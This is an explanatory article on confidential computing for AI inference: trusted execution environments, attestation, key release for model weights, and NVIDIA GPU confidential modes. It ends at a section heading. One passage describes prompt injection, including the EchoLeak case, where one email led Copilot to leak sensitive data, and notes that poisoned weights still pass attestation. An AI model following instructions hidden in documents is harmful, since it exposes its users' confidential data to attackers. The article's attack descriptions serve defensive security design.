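# AI security guarantees that depend on hardware, and what happens where the hardware is missing

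## Why do some security guarantees for AI need special hardware?

Confidential computing is a way of running software on someone else's computer without letting the computer's owner see the data the software is working on. The protection comes from circuits inside the processor, so only some chips offer it. Companies that provide AI models over the internet have begun to use it to back promises such as "we cannot read your prompts". Companies that build models hope it will stop whoever hosts their models from copying them.

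Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise a patient's record, but it did not train the model and does not own machines powerful enough to run it. It sends the record to a data centre, where the model runs on rented machines, and gets a summary back. The hospital may worry about who could read the record along the way. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that such security worries slow the adoption of language models in healthcare and finance.

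### Three parties who do not trust one another

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties to such a transaction. The model owner holds the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. The data owner, here the hospital, sends the prompts. The service provider runs the machines. The model owner wants to hide the weights and the model's architecture from the other two, and the hospital wants to hide the record and the summary from the model owner and the service provider. The service provider has no secret of its own to protect, but it wants to be able to assure its customers that it could not have seen theirs.

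One organisation can fill two of these roles. If a developer runs its own model in its own data centre, the hospital has only one other party to worry about. If the hospital installs a licensed model in its own server room, it also becomes the service provider, and the model owner has reason to worry about the hospital.

According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, service providers also have something to fear, because a customer's software may be malicious and try to break out into the host machine. Cloud companies have long defended themselves with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep each customer's software separate. Virtual machines protect the host from its customers, but the hospital is a customer and needs protection from the host.

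### Where ordinary encryption stops

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use while a processor computes on it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chipmakers and cloud companies, starts from this standard distinction. Encryption protects data well in the first two states. Someone who steals an encrypted disk, or eavesdrops on an encrypted connection between a hospital and a data centre, gets data they can't read.

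The problem arises when the model runs. A model produces an answer largely by multiplying the input by the weights, layer after layer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that these operations need the actual values of both and yield the actual values of the output. So at some point the record, the weights and the summary all exist unencrypted on a machine that the service provider controls. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that even with both kinds of encryption in place, a cloud provider can read, without any restriction, the memory of the virtual machines it operates. This also exposes the developer's own assets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends confidential computing for model weights and training code because thieves increasingly threaten both.

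Some mathematical techniques can compute on data that stays encrypted or is split among several parties. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) estimates that they slow computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000, which makes them too slow for conversation with a large model. For now, the model has to work on data in readable form, so the practical question is who else on the machine can see it.

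### Why a software guard is not enough

A provider can't lock out its own staff just by installing a program, because software runs in layers and, on an ordinary computer, a lower layer can inspect and alter everything above it. Applications run on top of the operating system, whose core, the kernel, allocates memory. In a cloud, the operating system runs on top of a further layer, the hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. Anyone who controls the layer a software guard runs in, or a lower one, can switch the guard off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a kernel module that isolates a process, where a second kernel module can disable or bypass the first. In the hospital's case, the provider controls the lowest layer, and the provider is the party the hospital wants to keep out.

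Even if the provider installs an honest guard, the hospital cannot inspect the machine to confirm it, and a dishonest provider could run a program that imitates the guard and returns all the right replies. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, by Russinovich, Costa and colleagues, says the protection should be rooted in hardware because operators could otherwise emulate the protected environment in software. Hardware can hold a secret that software cannot copy. At the end of production, the manufacturer can record a random secret in tiny fuses inside the chip, keep the matching public key, and issue a certificate for that key. The genuine chip can then sign statements that an imitation cannot. Such a secret is the usual root of trust, which means that every later proof depends on it.

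Software isolation is still useful against weaker attackers. Windows uses its hypervisor to isolate critical components from the Windows kernel, so that malware in the kernel cannot reach them. Russinovich and colleagues accept this as a form of protected environment with a weaker threat model, because the user still has to trust the hypervisor, and they describe Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as similar. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic list Amazon's Nitro System among the hardware technologies. The classification matters less than who controls the isolation, because the customer still has to trust Amazon if Amazon's own hypervisor enforces it.

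Hardware can reduce the number of parties a user must trust. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues that hardware protection can remove the need to trust operating-system vendors, peripheral makers, and service providers and their administrators. A hospital would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but that company has no obvious business reason to read patient records.

### What a trusted execution environment is

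A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a TEE as having three properties. Even the kernel cannot access its memory. Debugging features such as breakpoints and traces are disabled inside it, so nobody can watch or alter the program as it runs. It can also produce a signed proof of the code it is running, which is called attestation.

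According to ANSSI, memory isolation works roughly as follows. The processor fetches encrypted data from main memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs only to that workload. It computes on the decrypted values internally, then encrypts the results before writing them back. The keys stay in hardware, where even the most privileged software cannot reach them. An administrator who copied the contents of the memory chips would get only ciphertext.

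Isolation gives little protection without attestation. Even a perfectly isolated program could forward the hospital's record to an insurance company; *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same example. So the hospital checks the signed statement before sending the record, which it encrypts so that only the attested program can decrypt it. The model owner can do the same with the key to the weights.

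The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as "the protection of data in use" by means of computation "in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment" (TEE). Its separate definition of a TEE requires only that outsiders cannot view or alter the data, or alter the code, and makes attestation optional. ANSSI leaves Arm's TrustZone, a TEE common in phones, out of its analysis because TrustZone gives a remote party no way to verify the code. A hospital using a distant data centre needs a TEE with attestation so that it can verify the code running there.

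### The three parts of a guarantee

A full security guarantee states what it protects, against whom, and on what assumption. "The operator cannot read your prompts" is incomplete because it states no assumption. For the hospital, a full guarantee might be that the record and the summary stay secret from the provider's administrators and from anyone who has hacked their accounts, provided that the chip works as designed and the hospital has checked the attestation.

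AI services differ more than their advertising suggests in what they protect. A service can protect the weights and leave the prompts exposed, or the reverse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the provider decrypts each prompt before passing it to the trusted execution environment (TEE). The model owner's weights can still be fully protected, but a hospital using the service has no protection for its prompts against the provider.

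On the second part, ANSSI separates four kinds of attacker and reaches a different verdict on each.

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | What a TEE adds, according to ANSSI |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Exploit leaks between virtual machines | An extra layer; ordinary virtual machines should already give adequate protection |
| An administrator of the host | Read and write memory; modify a workload before it starts | Its core purpose, if the user attests all the code and hardens it against the host |
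| Someone with physical access to the server | Tap the memory and the connections between components | No protection to rely on; chipmakers exclude physical attacks |
| The manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain | Copy the private keys inside the chip | None; the design assumes that this party is honest |

Sources disagree about the third row. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts basic physical attacks as in scope, such as chilling memory chips to read them or plugging a hostile device into a port, and excludes only long or invasive work such as probing with an electron microscope. ANSSI, writing three years later, relied on the chipmakers' own security targets, so its answer is the safer one for a buyer. On the second row, ANSSI concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and it tells users who distrust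 their provider to find another or run their own hardware. The consortium says it aims only to make reading the data no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". How much harder a TEE makes it to steal the hospital's record depends on the attacker.

The third part is the assumption. Forough and colleagues list four that the research literature usually makes: the hardware's root of trust and its attestation behave as specified, the code inside the TEE is the code the user means to trust, the standard cryptography holds, and whoever checks the attestation does so correctly before handing over any secret. Together, these assume that nothing has failed in the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work for the guarantee to hold. On a machine without the hardware feature, the provider can make the same promise word for word, but it then depends on the provider behaving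 properly instead of on the chip working.

### What a TEE does not cover

A TEE does not fix flaws in the program it runs. ANSSI notes that confidential computing does not protect an application that has weak passwords or lets visitors inject commands into its database. It also does not guarantee that a service stays available. The provider can refuse to start the hospital's workload, slow it down or cut the power, and the Confidential Computing Consortium places such attacks out of scope.

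A TEE also does not make a model behave better or correct its mistakes, such as a wrong dose in a summary. Attestation can establish which model is running, but Forough and colleagues stress that it cannot establish whether the model's goals are benign. If someone poisoned the weights during training, the poisoned model will still pass attestation, and the TEE will keep its manipulated answers confidential.

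The model's answers are the hardest leak to close because a TEE has to let them out. In an attack called prompt injection, a document contains hidden instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user, and the model may then send confidential material to an attacker through its normal output. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which Forough and colleagues cite, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant give away sensitive data without any action by the user. Isolated memory would not have stopped this, because the exploit worked through the assistant's ordinary reading of mail and did not need access to the host's memory. Defences against leaks through the output have to be in the software. For models trained on health records, Russinovich and colleagues describe a program inside the TEE that limits how often anyone can query the model and adds noise to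 the results, which makes it harder to infer facts about individual patients. The hardware can ensure that this program runs unaltered.

### From security chips to the H100

The trusted platform module, the oldest relative of the TEE, protects keys and signs with them but cannot run arbitrary programs, as the Confidential Computing Consortium notes. A mobile-phone standard first formalised the TEE in 2006, according to ANSSI. Arm's TrustZone divided a processor into a secure and a normal world, and everything in the secure world had to trust one small kernel. Intel's SGX, which reached PC processors in 2015, let an application create its own protected region of memory, called an enclave, while the machine was running. Programmers had to split their applications in two to use it, and workloads that needed a lot of memory ran poorly. AMD instead protected the whole virtual machine, which it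 achieved in stages, according to Russinovich and colleagues. SEV encrypted the machine's memory, SEV-ES added the contents of the processor's registers, and SEV-SNP stopped the hypervisor from tampering with the memory's layout. Intel followed with TDX. These confidential virtual machines run existing software unchanged, but their trusted computing base is larger because it includes a whole operating system.

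All of this protected the main processor, but large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs). A record sent from a TEE to an ordinary GPU would be exposed in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's engineers started from a feature that stops software from copying decoded films out of graphics memory. On the Ampere generation of chips, this approach could hide data but could not hide code or guarantee the integrity of either. In the next generation, Hopper, NVIDIA added a root of trust to the chip itself, and the Hopper H100 was, by NVIDIA's account, the first GPU to support confidential computing. Early access began in July 2023. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page gives 25 April 2024 as the date general access was announced, though Allen and colleagues give June of that year. By 2026, Meta, Microsoft and Google were building production services for confidential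 inference on paired processor and GPU TEEs, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding what such services process.

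## How does a machine prove what it is running before it gets the keys?

Suppose the hospital's summarising service runs on a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, both in confidential computing mode. When the service provider switches the server on, the model's weights are already in storage, encrypted. A key server holds the decryption key and releases it only if the new machine passes a series of checks.

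The checks rely on hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters a single byte. The holder of a private key can sign a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

### Measuring the software at start-up

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, describes a small second processor on the same piece of silicon as the main one. This secure processor starts first, runs its own firmware and holds keys that the main processor cannot read. When the provider's hypervisor creates the hospital's virtual machine, the secure processor hashes the initial contents of its memory, one 4 KB page at a time:

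new digest = SHA-384 (old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its access permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each digest includes the one before it, so the final value, the measurement, depends on every page and the order in which the pages were loaded. Loading the same code at a different address also changes the measurement. In a typical launch, it covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's start-up files and settings, and the processor's initial state.

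This procedure, called measured boot, records whatever software loads. Secure boot refuses to run software that lacks an approved signature. The H100 uses secure boot for its own firmware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, a small processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the control firmware before starting it. AMD offers a similar check for a whole virtual machine. The virtual machine's owner can sign the expected measurement in advance, and the secure processor aborts the launch if the actual measurement differs. Without this option, an altered image still starts, and the owner finds out only by reading the report.

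The launch measurement leaves out everything that loads later, such as files on disk and downloaded code, which can include the program that serves the model. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in Kubernetes, the standard software for running packaged programs, called containers, across many machines. On the company's system, two containers on the same confidential virtual machine produce the same attestation even though they run different programs. A key server that checked only the launch measurement would give either program the other's secrets. The usual remedy is to extend the chain by having the measured kernel check the hash of whatever it loads next.

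### Signing the report

A dishonest host could copy a good measurement from elsewhere, so the virtual machine requests a signed report from the secure processor. The request travels over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor cannot read. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the firmware versions, a debugging flag, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine fills in.

The AMD chip derives its signing key from secrets in its fuses and from its firmware version. Every chip therefore has a different key, and the key changes when the firmware does. Intel and NVIDIA follow the same pattern with different keys (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*).

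| Report | Key that signs it | How the key leads back to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A key the chip derives from its fused secrets and firmware version | AMD's key for that processor family signs its certificate; AMD's root key signs the family key |
| Intel TDX | An attestation key in a separate Intel enclave on the same host | A second key, which Intel certifies, signs the attestation key |
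| NVIDIA H100 | An attestation key the GPU derives at start-up from its fused secret and firmware measurements | The GPU's fused identity key signs it; NVIDIA's root certificate stands at the end of the chain |

### Checking the report against known-good values

In a sample program for key release, Intel (2024) uses the standard names for the three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier examines it, and the relying party acts on the verdict. In the hospital's case, the relying party is the key server, which can examine the evidence itself or leave that to a separate service.

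The verifier begins with the signature. It downloads the certificate for that particular chip from AMD, follows the chain up to AMD's root key, and looks for any certificate that AMD has revoked. The primer advises verifiers to keep their own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. If the signature is valid, genuine AMD hardware produced the report. (Unless someone has extracted a key from a chip, which researchers have managed.)

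The verifier still has to check the report's contents, because a genuine chip will sign a report about any software. The measurement must match the value that the image's builder computed in advance. Debugging must be off, and the firmware must not be an older version with known flaws.

For the GPU, NVIDIA publishes the expected values in signed lists. The verifier downloads these and compares them with the 64 records in the H100's report, each of which contains a hash of some component or setting. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the result as either "success" or "fail". A machine can fail without having been tampered with, so a service needs a plan for such failures. For example, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may report a mismatched record, and says that Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix.

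### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

The hospital's record will pass through two chips, so the key server needs evidence about both. Intel (2026) describes how its verification service, Intel Trust Authority, combines this evidence. Software in the virtual machine collects a report from the processor and another from the GPU and sends both to Intel. Intel checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's verification service. Intel then issues a single signed token with both results. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel advises against attesting the GPU alone, because the GPU depends on the processor's TEE to establish trust and to manage the data it receives.

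Two valid reports do not prove that the two chips are working together. A dishonest provider could submit a report from a protected H100 in another rack while the virtual machine sends its data to a GPU with protection turned off. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an October 2025 article, explains that NVIDIA's reports were not tied to a specific virtual machine, and that the TEE.fail attack exploited this by "borrowing" a report from another GPU.

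One way to tie the GPU's report to the virtual machine's is to put one inside the other. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and embeds it in the user-data field of its own Intel report, so that one signature covers both. The field holds only 64 bytes, so anything longer is stored as a hash. This proves that the attested virtual machine accepted that particular GPU report, but it is weaker evidence of where the GPU is.

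Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for reporting whether a machine's components are bound to one another. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, have the relying party, such as a key server, release secrets only when the processor, the virtual machine and every GPU are provably bound to one another. A field in the token records whether they are bound as "true", "false" or "unknown". The July 2026 version still lists this field as optional, so a key server that checks only for an overall pass could release a key without proof of binding. The draft also assumes that nobody plugs in another GPU after the check, because the token describes the machine only at the moment it produced the evidence.

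*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Since chipmakers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks, a machine in someone's workshop is a much greater risk than one in a guarded data centre. The paper's design adds evidence from the trusted platform module in the cloud's server and checks that all the evidence came from the same physical chassis.

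### Tying the report to a fresh session key

An attacker could save a good report, change the software, and then present the old report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the virtual machine copies it into the 64 bytes it controls in the report. An old report will contain the wrong number.

The nonce does not stop an attacker who passes messages along. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls designs that bind only a nonce weak. Suppose an attacker has diverted the hospital's connection to a machine of their own:

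1. The hospital sends a nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the genuine service.
2. The genuine service returns a report with that nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the hospital.
3. The hospital finds the right chip, the right software and the right nonce, and sends the patient's record over its connection to the attacker.
4. The attacker reads the record, sends it on to the genuine service, and returns the genuine summary.

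In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this outcome an endpoint-substitution relay. The hospital gets a correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything.

To prevent this, the virtual machine generates a new key pair inside the TEE, keeps the private key there, and puts a hash of the public key in the report's 64 bytes. If the hospital encrypts the record with that public key, the attacker can still forward the message but cannot read it.

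The key should also be new for each session. Many designs bind the report to a long-lived key that the service uses for every connection. Anyone who steals that key can set up a false endpoint, and the genuine report will still appear to match it. Gu and colleagues' TLSLatch system instead attests the one-time key of each connection in TLS, the protocol behind ordinary secure websites, and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. This stronger binding need not be slower. On a server with a processor from the Chinese maker Hygon, TLSLatch completed small requests in 57 to 66% less time than a design that runs one encrypted connection inside another.

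### Releasing the key to the weights

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model owner encrypts the weights with a data key, and the data key with a master key that stays on the key server. The virtual machine sends the server the encrypted data key and its attestation, which contains a one-time public key. If the attestation passes, the server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the one-time public key, and sends it back. Only the TEE has the private key needed to decrypt it. The virtual machine can then decrypt the weights inside protected memory and load them onto the GPU over an encrypted link.

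Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an attempt to standardise this exchange. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released it as a developer preview in September 2026. The attestation binds the key server's single-use challenge, the measurement and a transport key to one launch, and the model owner can later withdraw access. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. However, the 91 checks in the public test suite use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's cryptography, so passing them shows that the protocol's logic works but does not test the hardware.

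According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. But the report cannot reflect anything that happens after it is produced. If someone breaks into the virtual machine an hour later, the decrypted weights are already in its memory.

Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, with the powers of its most privileged user. Memory encryption doesn't stop someone who is already inside. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore measures the AI program separately while it runs and gives the keys to that program alone. It also disables the features that would let the administrator dump the program's memory.

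### Where to put the key server

The attestation check protects the weights only if nobody can change the rule that requires it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key server, and the choice largely determines what a thief can do with a stolen administrator account.

| Place | Stolen cloud administrator account | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud's own key service | The thief edits the rule and decrypts the weights | The model owner must trust the provider |
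| The model owner's own machine | The thief can take the encrypted weights but cannot edit the rule | The owner must build and defend a key server |
| Inside the TEE | The thief can shut the service down, but the key never leaves the TEE | The key is hard to preserve across restarts |

The cloud provider's own key management service is the most convenient option because it often supports attestation rules already. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of an attack on Amazon's cloud. A thief with access to the model owner's administrator account finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, and makes one edit to the key's policy to gain permission to decrypt. Even a TEE that works perfectly can't stop this attack, because the attack bypasses it. The cloud provider could do the same without having to steal an account.

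If the key server runs on the model owner's machine, nobody can change that policy through the cloud account. An administrator account on the key server is still worth stealing, and connections to the server now cross the internet. The owner also has to write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake in that code could let a malicious image obtain the key.

In the third arrangement, the TEE generates the key, and the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a report by the research institute RAND as effectively requiring this for models at the two highest of its five security levels. Some TEEs based on virtual machines have no lasting storage of their own, so the key may have to stay in encrypted memory on a machine that is never switched off. EnclaveX and Confidential AI use a variant in which the key server runs in its own TEE. In EnclaveX, users attest the key server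 before uploading their rules. The arrangement is only as secure as the controls on changing those rules or updating the key server's code. If an ordinary administrator can do either, attackers have a reason to target that administrator's account.

The model owner also needs to keep the rules for releasing keys up to date. If the owner discovers a flaw in an old version of the serving program but leaves its measurement on the approved list, an attacker can run that version, pass attestation without forging anything, and use the flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing retired versions and logging every decryption. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when the service needs a key.

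### Encrypting the hospital's prompt

The model is now running, and the hospital can send its first record. In the design that protects the weights but leaves prompts exposed, the encrypted connection ends at the provider's gateway, which decrypts each request and passes it to an available server. Encrypting the record again on the way into the TEE would not hide it from the provider, whose gateway has already decrypted it. At most, this arrangement keeps the record from the model owner.

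To hide the record from the provider as well, the system must decrypt it only inside the TEE. Gu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The gateway can pass the hospital's connection through without decrypting it, or it can decrypt an outer layer to see where to send the request, while the record stays in an inner layer that only the TEE can decrypt. Alibaba's confidential inference service uses the second method. With both methods, the provider handles the record but never holds the key to it, and the summary returns the same way.

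The hospital can take the TEE's public key from the attestation, as in the relay example. It can also encrypt the record through a key service that lets only the attested TEE decrypt it, but then anyone who can edit the service's rules can read the record. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced open-source tools from Google for customers who do not want to write this software themselves. One part runs in the customer's application and the other in the inference server inside the TEE. Together they set up an attested connection before the customer sends any prompt.

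### Why a matching hash is not enough

Every check so far compares a measurement with an expected value, so a program that leaks patient records will pass if its measurement matches. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the measurement as "an identity, not a behavioural assertion."

So someone has to read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider two arrangements. If the model owner and the provider share the code privately, each can check that it does not leak what they want to protect, but the hospital has to trust them. If the code is open, the hospital or an auditor it trusts can check too. Publishing the code need not expose the model, since the program should be a generic loader that receives the weights and architecture separately, in encrypted form.

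The attestation covers the compiled program, not the source that people read. If the model owner compiles it, the owner could add a few lines that save prompts. The provider could do the same to save weights, and an intruder on the build machine could do either. With a reproducible build, each party compiles the published source independently and compares the results. If they match byte for byte, nobody added anything during the build. A timestamp in a file, a compiler whose output varies or a library without a fixed version will change the measurement. Every stage also has to be reproducible, from the program to its container to the final image.

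If an exact rebuild is impossible, auditors can use tools that compare the compiled program with the source, or the parties can rely on an outside organisation to build the program and publish the evidence. The key server can also accept any image that carries a particular signature. It then doesn't have to track every version, but this means trusting the signer's judgement about all future versions.

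Commercial providers are still working toward this kind of proof. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian developer Cohere planned, as of September 2026, to open the full serving software of its confidential product so that auditors could confirm that it does not log or leak data. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that clouds do not always provide evidence for the whole stack, and that customers often see little or nothing of the code that runs inside the virtual machine. If the cloud provides no measurement for part of the stack, the hospital cannot check that part.

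### Who runs the verifier

Most hospitals will not check certificate chains themselves. If they leave it to a service that the cloud provider runs, the provider is vouching for its own machines. Google's Confidential Space, which lets several organisations process data together without showing it to one another or to Google, works this way by default. Yu, Yeluri and colleagues write in *Intel Tiber Trust Authority Integrates with Google Cloud Confidential Space* that customers in regulated industries such as healthcare need the verifier to be separate from the infrastructure provider.

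Intel Trust Authority now fills that role. Intel opened the integration as a private preview in April 2025, and Lugani and Narjala announced general availability in June 2026. The service examines the chip, the operating system and the workload, then issues a token that the customer's key server can require before releasing anything.

The separation is only partial. According to Yu and colleagues, who work at Intel and Google, Intel by default compares the operating-system image and firmware with reference values that Google supplies. Intel can independently confirm that the machine runs what Google published, but someone else has to examine what Google published. Intel also makes the processor, so the hospital depends on one company for both the signature and its verification. The hospital doesn't have to trust another company, but it also gets no independent check of the chip. Apple's Private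 Cloud Compute on Google Cloud uses Google's Titan security chip as well as Intel TDX.

Customers can check the verifier to some extent. Intel's Faithful Verification feature provides evidence that each service behind a token was running in an enclave with the measurement Intel expected. Intel Trust Authority can also use a locally installed verifier for the GPU report instead of calling NVIDIA's service each time, although the local verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

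## How is the protection extended to AI accelerators, and what does it cost?

A TEE on the main processor protects the hospital's record only until the model starts running on the GPU, a separate chip connected to the processor by a link called PCIe. The weights, the record and the unfinished summary all cross that link. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend this protection to accelerators such as GPUs.

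### An accelerator with its own TEE

In the stronger design, the accelerator is itself a TEE with its own attestation. It accepts encrypted data, decrypts it only in its private memory, and encrypts the results before sending them out.

If only the accelerator holds the decryption key, the processor forwards encrypted data it cannot decrypt, and the software on the processor needs no TEE. Otherwise, the processor also needs a TEE, which decrypts the data, prepares it for the model, and encrypts it again under a key it shares with the accelerator.

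NVIDIA's GPUs work in the second way, alongside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. As *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out, breaking into that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

### An ordinary accelerator attached to the processor's TEE

The other design works with accelerators that lack these features or have them switched off. The provider reserves the accelerator for the TEE, which the processor or the hypervisor can enforce, for example by letting only the TEE's processor cores address the accelerator. Alternatively, the provider can treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight".

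The most obvious gap is the PCIe link. Data crosses it unencrypted, so anyone who taps it can read the record, the weights and the summary. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) notes that PCIe analysers, which record all the traffic on a connector, are common in the industry, where engineers use them to debug new chips.

On Intel and AMD machines, devices normally cannot reach a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so data for the GPU has to pass through memory that the host can also read. If nothing encrypts the data first, a hostile administrator can copy it from there without tapping a connection.

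With confidential computing mode off, an administrator of the host can also freely read and change an H100's control registers and memory over PCIe, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. To measure part of the difference the mode makes, the researchers read every four-byte field in the 16 MB range of addresses that holds the control registers, about 4.2 million reads in each mode. The share of fields that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on. NVIDIA has not published what those fields do, and the researchers ask it to.

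Attackers can also reach the data through debugging tools, such as memory dumps and performance counters, unless the provider disables them. If the accelerator cannot sign an attestation report, the hospital also can't verify that the provider has disabled these tools.

### The encrypted paths on an NVIDIA system

When a confidential virtual machine starts using an H100, NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU establish a shared secret. They use it to derive 44 keys, with separate keys for each kind of traffic.

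The GPU keeps the decrypted data in a protected region of its memory, and a firewall blocks the host and other devices from reaching it. Large data-centre GPUs do not encrypt this region. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study of Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after Hopper, gives this as the reason they can compute at almost full speed. In its tests, large matrix multiplications on a Blackwell B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed. An attacker who opened the chip package and probed the memory inside could read the data, but NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. The RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU with external memory chips, does encrypt the data it sends to them.

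The weights, prompts and answers travel as bulk copies, through a piece of shared memory called a bounce buffer:

1. The driver encrypts a block of data inside the virtual machine's private memory, using AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering.
2. It writes the encrypted block to the bounce buffer, which the host can read.
3. The GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.

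The summary comes back by the same route. Both ends also count the messages, so the check fails if an attacker records an encrypted block and resends it later.

NVIDIA has not published the source code of CUDA, the software layer through which AI programs use its GPUs, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* could only infer how CUDA protects the weights and prompts. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They copied 8.25 GiB out of a GPU and measured 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption routine on the processor, which suggests that the whole copy was encrypted.

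A second path, the command channel, carries instructions to the GPU. The driver encrypts the commands, but the H100 researchers found that most of the bookkeeping data for them stays readable in shared memory. A hostile host can see when commands are sent, and it might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them by changing the pointers that mark the next command. The researchers could also tell large transfers from small ones by how long they took. They reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data too.

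The third path, NVLink, connects GPUs directly. Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange values derived from the hospital's record and the model's weights. NVIDIA's three confidential modes differ in how they handle this path.

### Which links each mode leaves unencrypted

In single-GPU mode, each confidential virtual machine gets one GPU. Traffic over PCIe is encrypted and NVLink is not used, so no link carries readable data. This limits the machine to models that fit on one GPU.

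For larger models, NVIDIA added a mode called Protected PCIe to its Hopper generation. It gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. The mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance, according to its announcement of the mode. No other customer shares the switches, and attestation covers them as well as the GPUs. But someone with physical access who tapped the links between the GPUs could read intermediate results.

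Protected PCIe also cannot replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running, so the customer has to shut the machine down and start it again to get new ones. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that a sophisticated attacker with full control of the host could collect encrypted traffic and try to break the key. In August 2025, single-GPU mode on Blackwell had no key replacement either.

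Blackwell's multi-GPU mode encrypts NVLink as well, using cipher hardware built into the link, and gives a virtual machine up to eight GPUs. The mode became available later than the chips, and the August 2025 release notes still listed a limit of one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s were working with version 590 of the driver.

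| Mode | GPUs per confidential virtual machine | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not in use |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Multi-GPU (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Blackwell's mode lets several customers share one server. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on a B300 server, and each saw only its own two GPUs. A program on the host sets up the switches that connect the GPUs, and the customer's attestation doesn't cover that program or the routes it sets. The hospital can verify its virtual machine and its GPUs, but it has to trust the provider about where the switches send the encrypted traffic between those GPUs.

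### How trusted device I/O would remove the bounce buffer

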